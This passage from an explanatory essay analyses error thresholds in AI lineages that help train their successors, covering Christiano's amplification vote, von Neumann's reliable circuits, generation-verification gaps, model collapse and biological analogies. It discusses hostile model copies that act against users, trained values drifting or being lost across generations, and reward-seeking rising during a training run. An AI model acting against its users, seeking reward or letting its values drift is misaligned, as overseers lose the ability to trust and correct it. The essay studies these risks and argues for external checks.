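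The second step, reliability amplification, reduces the failure rate again. Three copies each propose an answer, then discuss the proposals and vote. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, and two good copies always outvote a bad one, the vote fails with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3ε² when ε is small. This is the same formula as in the earlier majority-vote example.

If the ability step multiplies failures by ten and a three-way vote follows, the new failure rate is about

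3(10ε)² = 300ε²

This equals ε at 1/300, or 0.33%, which is the threshold. From 0.2%, the failure rate falls to 0.12%, 0.043% and 0.006% over three generations. From 0.5%, it rises to 0.75%, 1.7% and 8.5%. (Without the approximations, the threshold is 0.35%.)

An ability step that multiplies failures by k has a threshold of about 1/(3k²), so doubling k cuts the threshold to a quarter. Extra votes raise it, to about 1.9% when k = 10 and nine copies vote in two layers of three. With k = 10, no number of votes can raise it above 6.7%, because at that error rate the ten-decision answer is wrong half the time.

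### What the vote needs

Christiano worries less about ordinary mistakes than about a copy that acts against its users. He assumes that each copy is hostile with probability ε and well-behaved otherwise, whatever the question. He treats questions that make nearly every copy fail as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

Even a small share of common failures changes the threshold. If all three copies share a fraction h of their failures, the vote removes none of these, and the new rate is about 10hε + 300(1 − h)²ε². Training can also add failures of its own in each generation:

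| Assumption | Threshold for the starting failure rate |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, none added | 0.33% |
| Copies share 5% of their failures | 0.18% |
| Copies share 10% or more | none, the rate rises from any start |
| Training adds 0.05 percentage points per generation | 0.27%, and the rate cannot stay below 0.06% |
| Training adds more than 0.083 points | none, the rate rises from any start |

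So a model with a failure rate of 0.2% would get worse if its copies shared just one failure in twenty. This is the most serious weakness of the scheme, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

According to Christiano, the copies must also be able to agree on a good answer, which is difficult when there are many good ones. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies cannot tell good answers from bad, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1%. On long tasks, they must agree on a plan too, because otherwise choosing one copy's first action commits the group to that copy for the rest of the task.

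The copies also need roughly equal abilities. With three copies, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 3ε. If that copy is clever enough to persuade the others every time, the vote triples the failure rate instead of reducing it.

Where good copies recognise each other only imperfectly, Christiano expects a vote to divide the failure rate by some constant R instead of squaring it. The vote also costs some ability, Δ, because the copies spend time arguing. If an ability step adds Δ′ and multiplies failures by R′, the loop makes progress when

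Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

For example, with R′ = 10 and R = 3, about 2.1 votes cancel the failures from one ability step, so the step has to add more than 2.1 times the ability lost in one vote. In this version, the starting failure rate does not matter.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the ability step on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A fixed program, standing in for a human expert, showed how to split each question into easier ones and combine the answers. Copies of the model answered the easier questions, and the model then trained on the combined answers. It learned almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, but it used about twice as much computation per question.

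The model in this experiment began by answering at random, so its starting error rate was far above every threshold in the table. It still learned because the program could answer the simplest questions without it, and those correct answers made slightly harder questions solvable. A model with a high error rate can therefore still improve if an outside source keeps supplying correct steps to build on. But the tasks all had exact answers and a known way to split them, which is rarely true of the work Christiano had in mind.

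### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann's work on circuits, the source of the 1/6 limit in the first section, addresses a similar problem. His 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*, start with a memory circuit that stores a signal by feeding its output back to itself. If the circuit errs with probability ε in each cycle, its advantage over guessing is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each time. At a 1% error rate, half the advantage is gone after 34 cycles.

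Von Neumann's remedy was to alternate gates that do the machine's work with gates that take a majority vote. Let η be the error rate of the incoming signals. A working gate with three inputs may fail if any input is wrong, so its error rate can be as high as ε + 3η. A voting gate reduces the error rate to ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). Like Christiano's loop, the circuit first multiplies the error rate and then roughly squares it.

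His proof that this works requires gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time. At that limit, about 6% of the signals are wrong. With gates that fail 0.41% of the time, 2% are. The figure of 0.73% belongs to this particular design, whereas 1/6 limits every design that uses three-input gates and sends each gate's output to only one other gate. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the exact limit to gates with any odd number of inputs, k:

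ε_k = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / [k·C(k−1, (k−1)/2)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The limit is 16.7% for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven, and it approaches 50% as gates get wider.

The gates in a circuit never improve, so the final output can never be more reliable than the last gate. In Christiano's loop, by contrast, the voting group becomes the next model, and copies of that model form the next group. The failure rate can therefore shrink towards zero, or grow until the model nearly always fails. Training also avoids a problem with von Neumann's first design, which he called impractical because the number of gates roughly tripled with each layer. But the loop depends on the next model learning the group's behaviour accurately.

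Von Neumann assumed that gates fail independently but noted that dependent failures would be more realistic. In a later design, he shuffled the wires between layers so that the inputs to each vote did not come from the same gate. Models have no equally simple remedy, because copies of a model share all their parameters.

### Judging better than producing

When there are many good answers, Christiano's vote relies on the copies recognising a good answer more reliably than they produce one. Many self-training methods rely on the same difference, which researchers call the generation–verification gap. A model that judges well can select the best of its own answers and train on them, but it has less to learn as its typical answers get closer in quality to the selected ones.

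Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with two equations. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers and U_v its uncertainty about the answers that it selects as best. Lower values count as better. With G = U_s − U_v as the gap,

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

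Here α and β are the speeds at which producing and judging improve, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives learning. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β. The gap then shrinks exponentially from its starting value, G₀, to b/k, which need not be zero, and the model's total improvement is

[α/(α − β)]·(G₀ − b/k)

If judging does not improve, β is 0 and the model gains only the part of the gap that closes. If judging improves half as fast as producing, the gain is twice as large. The gain grows without limit as β approaches α, so progress over many generations depends mostly on whether judging keeps pace with producing. In both the theory and the experiments, a limited amount of outside judging helped about equally whenever it arrived.

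The equations describe the general shape of training but are not derived from how networks learn. They also use uncertainty as a stand-in for quality. This fails when a model becomes confident in wrong answers, as in the collapses onto a single reply.

Accuracy in the logic-puzzle experiment of *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* followed a similar curve. With the best setting in each round, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 9.7 percentage points, then 2.6, then 0.8. Each gain was about 30% of the one before. If that pattern continued, accuracy would level off near 44.5%, though this estimate is rough because the scores vary by about two points. But when the model did one round of self-training and then trained on correct judgements, it reached 53.2%, so it could still learn more and its own judgements were limiting it.

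Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied where the gap comes from. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could tell a true version from a false one. Every model learned to judge the facts before it could state them. With enough training the gap usually closed, though one small model kept it throughout. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

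Training on unrelated facts reopened the gap. The models soon lost much of their ability to state the invented facts, while their judgement declined more slowly and levelled off. A gap of this kind could help a later model recover something its predecessor knew, but it offers nothing new to learn. A large gap therefore does not always mean that a model is about to improve.

When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models to change a fact, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the new and the old as correct. Used as an evaluator, such a model has a J of about zero for telling the two answers apart, so it would not stop the next generation from drifting back to the old one.

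Davidson and colleagues found a similar order in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor judge the most obscure facts, could judge but not state somewhat better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known. This shows that the gap exists in large commercial models, but not that they can use it to improve. The researchers supplied the false versions, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to reject.

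### A critical level of ability

In Song and Zhu's theory from the first section, the outcome also depends on whether judging keeps pace with producing. A model of ability b improves if the training data from its pipeline (quality p) is better than its direct output (quality l). The pipeline includes everything that improves on a raw answer, such as voting, checking and selection.

Suppose direct output has quality l = b and the pipeline's output has quality p = 1.5b − 0.2. The two are equal at b = 0.4, the critical ability level that separates growth from collapse. A model at 0.45 gets training data of quality 0.475 and improves, which widens the gap between p and l. A model at 0.35 gets data of quality 0.325 and declines.

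If the pipeline's quality is instead p = 0.5b + 0.2, the lines again cross at 0.4, but a model at 0.35 gets data of quality 0.375 and rises towards 0.4, while one at 0.45 gets data of quality 0.425 and falls towards it. Improvement and decline both level off at 0.4 because the pipeline's quality now rises more slowly with ability than the quality of the model's own output does. If the two rise equally fast, p − l is constant and every model moves in the same direction.

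Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if b is accuracy, the curve for p must eventually flatten. The growth above a critical level, which Song and Zhu call unbounded, then ends at a higher, stable crossing. In the three-copy vote, for example, the threshold is 0.5 and the stable endpoint is 1. Continued growth over many generations would need a steady supply of harder tasks on which the pipeline still outperforms the model.

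Sun and colleagues assume that judging improves more slowly than producing, which corresponds to the bounded case. Their equations fit training data well, which suggests that the self-training they studied was bounded too. However, they could not have found unlimited growth, because their equations exclude it.

Song and Zhu did not test their equation by training successive generations. Their experiments used five fixed Qwen models, with 7 billion to about 200 billion parameters, to choose among candidate solutions. In Tetris, a search program proposed moves and a model picked one. Giving the program more computation increased the number of lines cleared about three times as much when the program chose its own moves as when a model chose them.

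On 60 competition mathematics problems, the selecting models could beat a majority vote when choosing among at most five candidate solutions, but not among more. When the same model both wrote and selected the solutions, accuracy rose more steeply with model size than it did when the selector was fixed. Song and Zhu see this as a sign that improving both parts together could lead to continued growth. However, even the largest model selected solutions slightly less accurately than the majority vote did.

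They equate p with this combined system and l with the majority vote. Taken literally, this means even their largest model is below the critical level and training would make it worse. That is probably too pessimistic, because a majority vote is usually better than a model's direct output, and models have improved by training on their own majority votes. Researchers would have to train models of different starting ability with the same pipeline for several generations to find a real critical level.

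### Does a model have to understand itself?

Von Neumann also described a threshold for machines that build other machines. He argued that below a "critical size" each machine builds a simpler one, while above it a machine can build others at least as complex as itself. His self-reproducing machine carries a description of itself. One part builds a new machine from the description, another copies the description, and a controller puts the copy into the new machine.

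In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that AI self-improvement has a similar "introspection threshold". They conjecture that a system can keep improving without human help only if it can simulate its own workings, evaluate the result and change itself accordingly. Using the mathematician Stephen Kleene's theorem that programs can refer to their own code, they construct a program that simulates, evaluates and modifies itself for a limited number of steps.

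The construction shows that such programs are possible, but not that improvement requires them. Zhang and colleagues call the link to von Neumann an analogy, offer no scale for measuring the threshold and accept that crossing it would not guarantee better performance. Organisms have evolved greater complexity without simulating their own genomes. The training loops in earlier sections also improved models that had no access to their own parameters, because people supplied the training program and often the evaluator. The conjecture may help describe a fully autonomous system, but it gives no error rate or accuracy at which a loop would start to fail.

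### How far AI-led development has gone

Anthropic reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from almost none in February (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude was involved in some form in about 90% of the work, and roughly 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering. Claude was not yet working fully autonomously.

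Claude's judgement about research has also improved. At difficult points in real projects, it matched a human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This measures judging as well as producing, so it bears directly on whether the loop could sustain itself.

Progress has sped up less than the volume of code suggests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as the 2021–2025 average. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in an August 2026 risk report that it did not believe AI had even doubled the pace of its research. One possible reason is that coding is only part of the work. If coding were half of the job and became eight times as fast, the whole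 job would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

This kind of development is a looser feedback loop than those in the earlier sections. Claude affects its successor through code, experiments and choices of data, as well as text for it to imitate. People, software tests and experimental results can catch mistakes along the way. Christiano's threshold of 1/300 therefore does not directly apply, but his concern about failures that multiply with each generation still does.

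These figures measure work and speed, not whether a model's trained values survive in its successors. Anthropic is uncertain and warns, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that if models fully build their own successors, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood". Values can also shift within a single model, as they did when reward-seeking increased during the o3 training run.

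Small losses would compound over generations. If a trained value had a 99% chance of surviving each generation and was never restored once lost, it would have a 90% chance of surviving ten generations but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. A check that caught and repaired nine losses in ten would raise the chance of surviving a hundred generations to 90%. The check would have to come from outside the lineage, or at least not share its flaws, because a model that has lost a value may no longer flag the loss as a mistake.

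## How far does the biology carry over to models?

In a line of models that each help to build the next, every model inherits something from its predecessor, as organisms do. Researchers have therefore borrowed terms such as genome, mutation and selection from biology. For some of these terms, the same equation describes both processes. For others, the likeness is loose or fails:

| Biology | Training loop | How well it fits |
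|---|---|---|
| Population size | Number of examples each model learns from | Same equation, if the model reproduces its sample exactly |
| Immigration | Fresh real data | Same equation, under the same condition |
| Selection | Filter or reward | Same equation for a simple filter, nearly the same for reinforcement learning |
| Copying error | New mistakes that training adds | Same equation only if the mistakes are random and equally likely in every round |
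| Genome | Parameters, or the text a model learns from | Loose likeness, since developers can copy both exactly |
| Recombination | Merging models | Loose likeness, since merging usually averages the parents |
| Master sequence | The right answer | Fails for tasks with many good answers or changing goals |

### Where the equations match

Population size has the most exact counterpart. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that a model of single-word frequencies follows the Wright–Fisher process exactly if it retrains only on its own output. The population is the sample of words, not a group of models, so a developer enlarges it by generating more text. Riis does not claim that real language models work this way.

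How closely training matches natural selection depends on the training method. GRPO follows nearly the same equation as natural selection. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds that natural-gradient training, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the output probabilities, matches it exactly. Ordinary gradient training follows a "warped" version. Both kinds of gradient training concentrate probability on the best answers, but only the natural gradient preserves the relative probabilities of equally good answers.

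Random mutation can also resemble ordinary training. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues studied networks trained by changing parameters at random and using the training loss to choose which changes to keep. For very small changes, this is equivalent to gradient descent, the standard training method, with random noise added. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) instead pairs mutation with entropy regularisation, which keeps a model's outputs varied.

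Eigen's formula has an exact counterpart too, though only in an idealised loop. Suppose the next model reproduces the answers that a filter accepts, as in the first section, except that training spoils a share d of the right ones. If a is the share of right answers, then

a_next = (1 − d)·s·a / (s·a + 1 − a), where s = TPR/FPR

This is Eigen's map for the master's share, with 1 − d as the copying fidelity and s as the superiority. Right answers persist only if (1 − d)·TPR/FPR is above 1. For three evaluators from earlier sections, this gives:

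| Evaluator | TPR/FPR | Right answers disappear if training spoils more than | Long-run accuracy if training spoils 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, mathematics (60.8% and 2.0%) | 30.4 | 97% | 90% |
| AI judge, mathematics (83.8% and 33.6%) | 2.5 | 60% | 83% |
| Weak evaluator (80% and 60%) | 1.3 | 25% | 60% |

The weak evaluator has a J of 0.2, but the loop loses all its right answers if training makes more than a quarter of them wrong each round. A positive J therefore guarantees improvement only if training itself adds no errors.

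### Language models that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) let tiny language models evolve by copying and mutating their own parameters. Each model had 10,761 parameters, compared with billions in current systems, and had learned to write a single text of 2,030 characters. About 70% of the text was a program that copied the model's parameters and changed a few at random. Most of the rest controlled an agent that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones in a simple game.

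Each population held up to 100 models. A model left no offspring if its program did not run. Otherwise, models with higher game scores left more offspring on average. Hintze started 100 populations from each of four ancestors that differed only in their mutation rate, and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. The rates ranged from 3 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per parameter, or about 0.03 to 1.1 changed parameters per copy.

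The share of models that could reproduce fell over time, and faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. The surviving models improved only slightly at the game, from 50% to between 57% and 60% on average.

Hintze calls this mutational meltdown because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them, as in the small asexual populations that Lynch and colleagues studied. Most mutations that changed the text damaged the program, since the program took up most of the text.

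The numbers support this explanation. At the highest rate, about 34% of copies had no new mutation. The offspring of the surviving models filled all 100 places, so even one healthy parent would have left about 34 unmutated children. New mutations alone should therefore not have killed these populations. More likely, the survivors had accumulated damage that made their programs unreliable. These programs also set the mutation rate, so damage could in principle cause more damage. To confirm the feedback that defines a meltdown, Hintze would have to show that mutations accumulated faster as the number of working parents fell.

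Twelve populations at the highest rate "froze" instead. In each, a mutation inserted the characters "#0" into the line of the program that changed the parameters. The computer then ignored the rest of the line, and every copy was exact. An exact copier leaves about three times as many unmutated children as its rivals, so its descendants took over. In 80 further populations, Hintze gave exact copies no offspring, and all 80 populations died out.

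Selection lowers mutation rates in organisms too, but chance and the extra time and energy that accurate copying takes keep those rates above zero. A model's mutation rate can reach zero, and its lineage then stops adapting, which may be fatal if conditions change. *Mutation, Sexual Reproduction and Survival in Dynamic Environments* (2015) analyses populations subject to random disturbances. Under its assumptions, a population without mutation eventually dies out, while one with mutation has a chance of surviving forever.

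### How much real data a lineage needs

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, tests the comparison more broadly, with simulations, small trained networks and language models. The simulations start from Wright–Fisher resampling. Each model learns from n outputs of its predecessor and m fresh real examples. Diversity, the chance that two random outputs differ, settles at

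H = H*·m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²)

where H* is the diversity of the real data. If m is much smaller than n, this is close to H*·2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n. One real example per round preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%, whether the model also learns from 200 generated examples or two million. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb for isolated populations, which is one migrant per generation.

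Rare items can be lost even when overall diversity is high. A fact that occurs once in 10,000 real examples has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a round with ten real examples, and a 63% chance in a round with 10,000. The amount of real data a loop needs therefore depends on the rarest fact the developer wants to keep.

The earlier bell-curve result follows the same rule. When the share s of real data is small, the squared error settles near σ²/(2ns), where n is the total number of samples and ns is the number of real examples. But the rule covers only sampling error. The damage from errors that training adds depends on the share of real data, so ten real examples among two million would barely reduce it.

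The trained networks that generated sequences lost diversity more slowly than the simulation predicted, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image model favoured its most common outputs and lost diversity faster than predicted. It went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations when trained only on its own drawings, but it kept all thirty when 10% of the digits were real. Real data reduced the damage in every network. These tests varied the share of real data, whereas a test of Gilestro's rule would hold the number of real examples fixed and vary the amount of generated data.

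The framework is less useful for understanding accumulating errors. Gilestro compares model collapse to Muller's ratchet because a lineage that treats its own collapsed output as the truth never recovers what it lost. But the paper's table of correspondences lists the ratchet's mutational mechanism as "not modelled". The simulation covers the loss of rare items through sampling, but not the build-up of harmful mutations despite selection, so it cannot predict the error rate at which a lineage of models would start to decline.

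### Merging models

In biology, recombination can bring together useful mutations from two parents. It can also rebuild an undamaged genome from two damaged ones, which stops the ratchet. Developers can combine models by averaging their parameters, which Gilestro treats as a form of recombination.

Gilestro merged versions of the language model Qwen2.5, each trained on a different kind of task. The merged 7-billion-parameter model scored 87%, compared with 81% for the best specialist. On harder tasks, however, an averaged model scored 41%, the same as the best specialist, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 50%. Averaging weakens a skill that only one parent has, whereas an offspring inherits a gene whole or not at all.

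Repeated merging did serious damage. Three lines of smaller models each learned one new skill per generation for six generations:

| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if it beats the unmerged model | 79% |
| Merge with the line's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Merge with another line every generation | 27% |

The lines that could refuse a merge avoided collapse, but by the last generation they refused every one.

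Gilestro traces failed merges to conflicting conventions, such as answering "yes" or "no" in one model and "1" or "2" in the other. Networks that had trained separately for much longer still merged well if they had learned no conflicting rules. The rate at which two language models disagreed on the same questions predicted the damage moderately well (a correlation of 0.45), while the distance between their parameters did not. Conflict does not fully explain the collapse over six generations, because introducing the conflicting skills later did not delay it.

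### Where the comparison breaks down

Organisms must copy their genomes to reproduce, and they always make some mistakes. A developer can copy a model's parameters exactly any number of times, so a stored model has no error threshold. Errors enter when training changes the model. A model's "mutation rate" therefore depends on the training procedure, which the developer can change.

Developers can also use saved checkpoints and old datasets to restore what a lineage has lost. This stops Muller's ratchet, but only if somebody notices the loss, and a model may forget a rare fact that no test covers. Restoring an older checkpoint also discards whatever later models learned.

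Mutations in organisms arise whether or not they are useful and usually differ between individuals, whereas a language model's changes tend to repeat the same patterns. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to modify a short program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. They ran 150 of these chains, using 50 differently worded instructions. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures. A conventional method that replaced random parts of the program produced about 143 per chain.

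The outcome depended heavily on the instruction and the model. An instruction asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140 structures on average. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225, and Claude Sonnet 4 as few as one. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per instruction and used a single, very simple programming language. The models' parameters never changed, so this convergence is not model collapse. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for repeated rewriting of text and notes that variety can increase.

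Errors with a common direction add up much faster than random ones, which partly cancel. Hintze also found non-random losses when a fresh copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on the original model's text. After 2 billion tokens, the copy had recovered about a third of the original's advantage over guessing on seven benchmarks. It was better at keeping the facts that the original predicted with the most confidence.

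Directed change can also be an advantage. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population whose environment has suddenly changed. In its main example, natural selection alone takes 145 generations to remove 99% of the resulting loss in growth. With inherited learning, this takes 22 generations, or about 6 if agents also test one new variant of themselves per generation.

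This assumes that the agents aim at the right target. If their evaluator has the wrong target, they settle on the wrong behaviour, and testing more variants makes them settle on it sooner. Natural selection can still slowly correct the population if some members have kept the right behaviour. If the best behaviour is to choose an action 60% of the time but the evaluator favours 55%, Lo and Zhao's formula implies that selection takes about 450 generations to cut the loss to a hundredth of its initial value.

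Most training has no such independent correction, because developers decide what to reward. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call this a "breeder" scenario and contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they also argue that a model could identify the abilities it needs and insert the code for them, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages.

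Eigen's theory assumes a constant error rate, whereas a model's copying accuracy depends on its current state. In another of Hintze's experiments, each model wrote out a text to train a fresh model, and its errors acted as mutations. Models that had memorised the text better made fewer errors. Over 16 generations, selection raised the share of exact copies from 5.5% to 92%. This resembles the feedback in Orgel's theory.

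Such feedback can create a threshold that Eigen's formula lacks. Suppose training with the weak evaluator from the table spoils a share 0.8e² of the accepted right answers, where e is the model's error rate. The loop then has an unstable fixed point at an error rate of about 31%. A model that starts at 30% improves, while one that starts at 35% degrades until it gets everything wrong.

Learning also differs from molecular copying because a model draws on many examples at once rather than a single template. Random mistakes in those examples can cancel out, as they did in the earlier addition experiments.

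Finally, most tasks have no fixed master sequence. An essay question, unlike an arithmetic problem, has many good answers, and developers change their goals and tests over time. A model can also keep what selection rewards while losing other things. In one lineage that Hintze followed, selection rewarded only efficient and accurate copying. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 facts in its text had changed, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. A single threshold for the whole model would not show such losses.

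### Does the biology predict anything new?

Gilestro concludes that population genetics applies to models "almost wholesale". A more cautious claim is that the balance between correction and corruption carries over, even if the details do not. A lineage of molecules or models improves when it corrects more errors than it introduces. The limit on self-revision, c/(c + g), expresses such a balance, as does mutation–selection balance in biology.

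This defence is correct, but the same could be said of any process with gains and losses. The comparison is more useful if it predicts something that theories of training do not, and many of its predictions already follow from those theories. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) concludes from probability theory alone that diversity vanishes, and the rule about the number of real examples follows from the bell-curve calculation. Two of Gilestro's biological predictions also failed. Lines of models did not reject merges more often when their partner had less to offer, and replacing the worst line with the best did not make the early benefit of merging last.

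Eigen's formula does suggest a new test, on the length of answers. Suppose one wrong step ruins an answer, and training gets each step wrong with probability u. Right answers of L steps then persist only if

L < ln(TPR/FPR)/u, approximately

At u = 0.001, the limit is about 910 steps with the AI judge from the table and 3,400 with the reward model. As with Eigen's limit, reducing the error per step matters more than raising the ratio. Researchers could test this by varying answer length and evaluator quality together. The limit is too low if models can repair a faulty step using what they learned from other examples.

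Evolutionary theory also predicts that selection will reduce mutation when offspring inherit the copying method. This happened in Hintze's populations, which froze even though models with higher game scores left more offspring. Theories of training make no such prediction because they assume that a developer sets the procedure. The prediction could apply if models wrote the training programs for their successors and each generation inherited those programs. Selection might then favour programs that preserve a model over programs that improve it.
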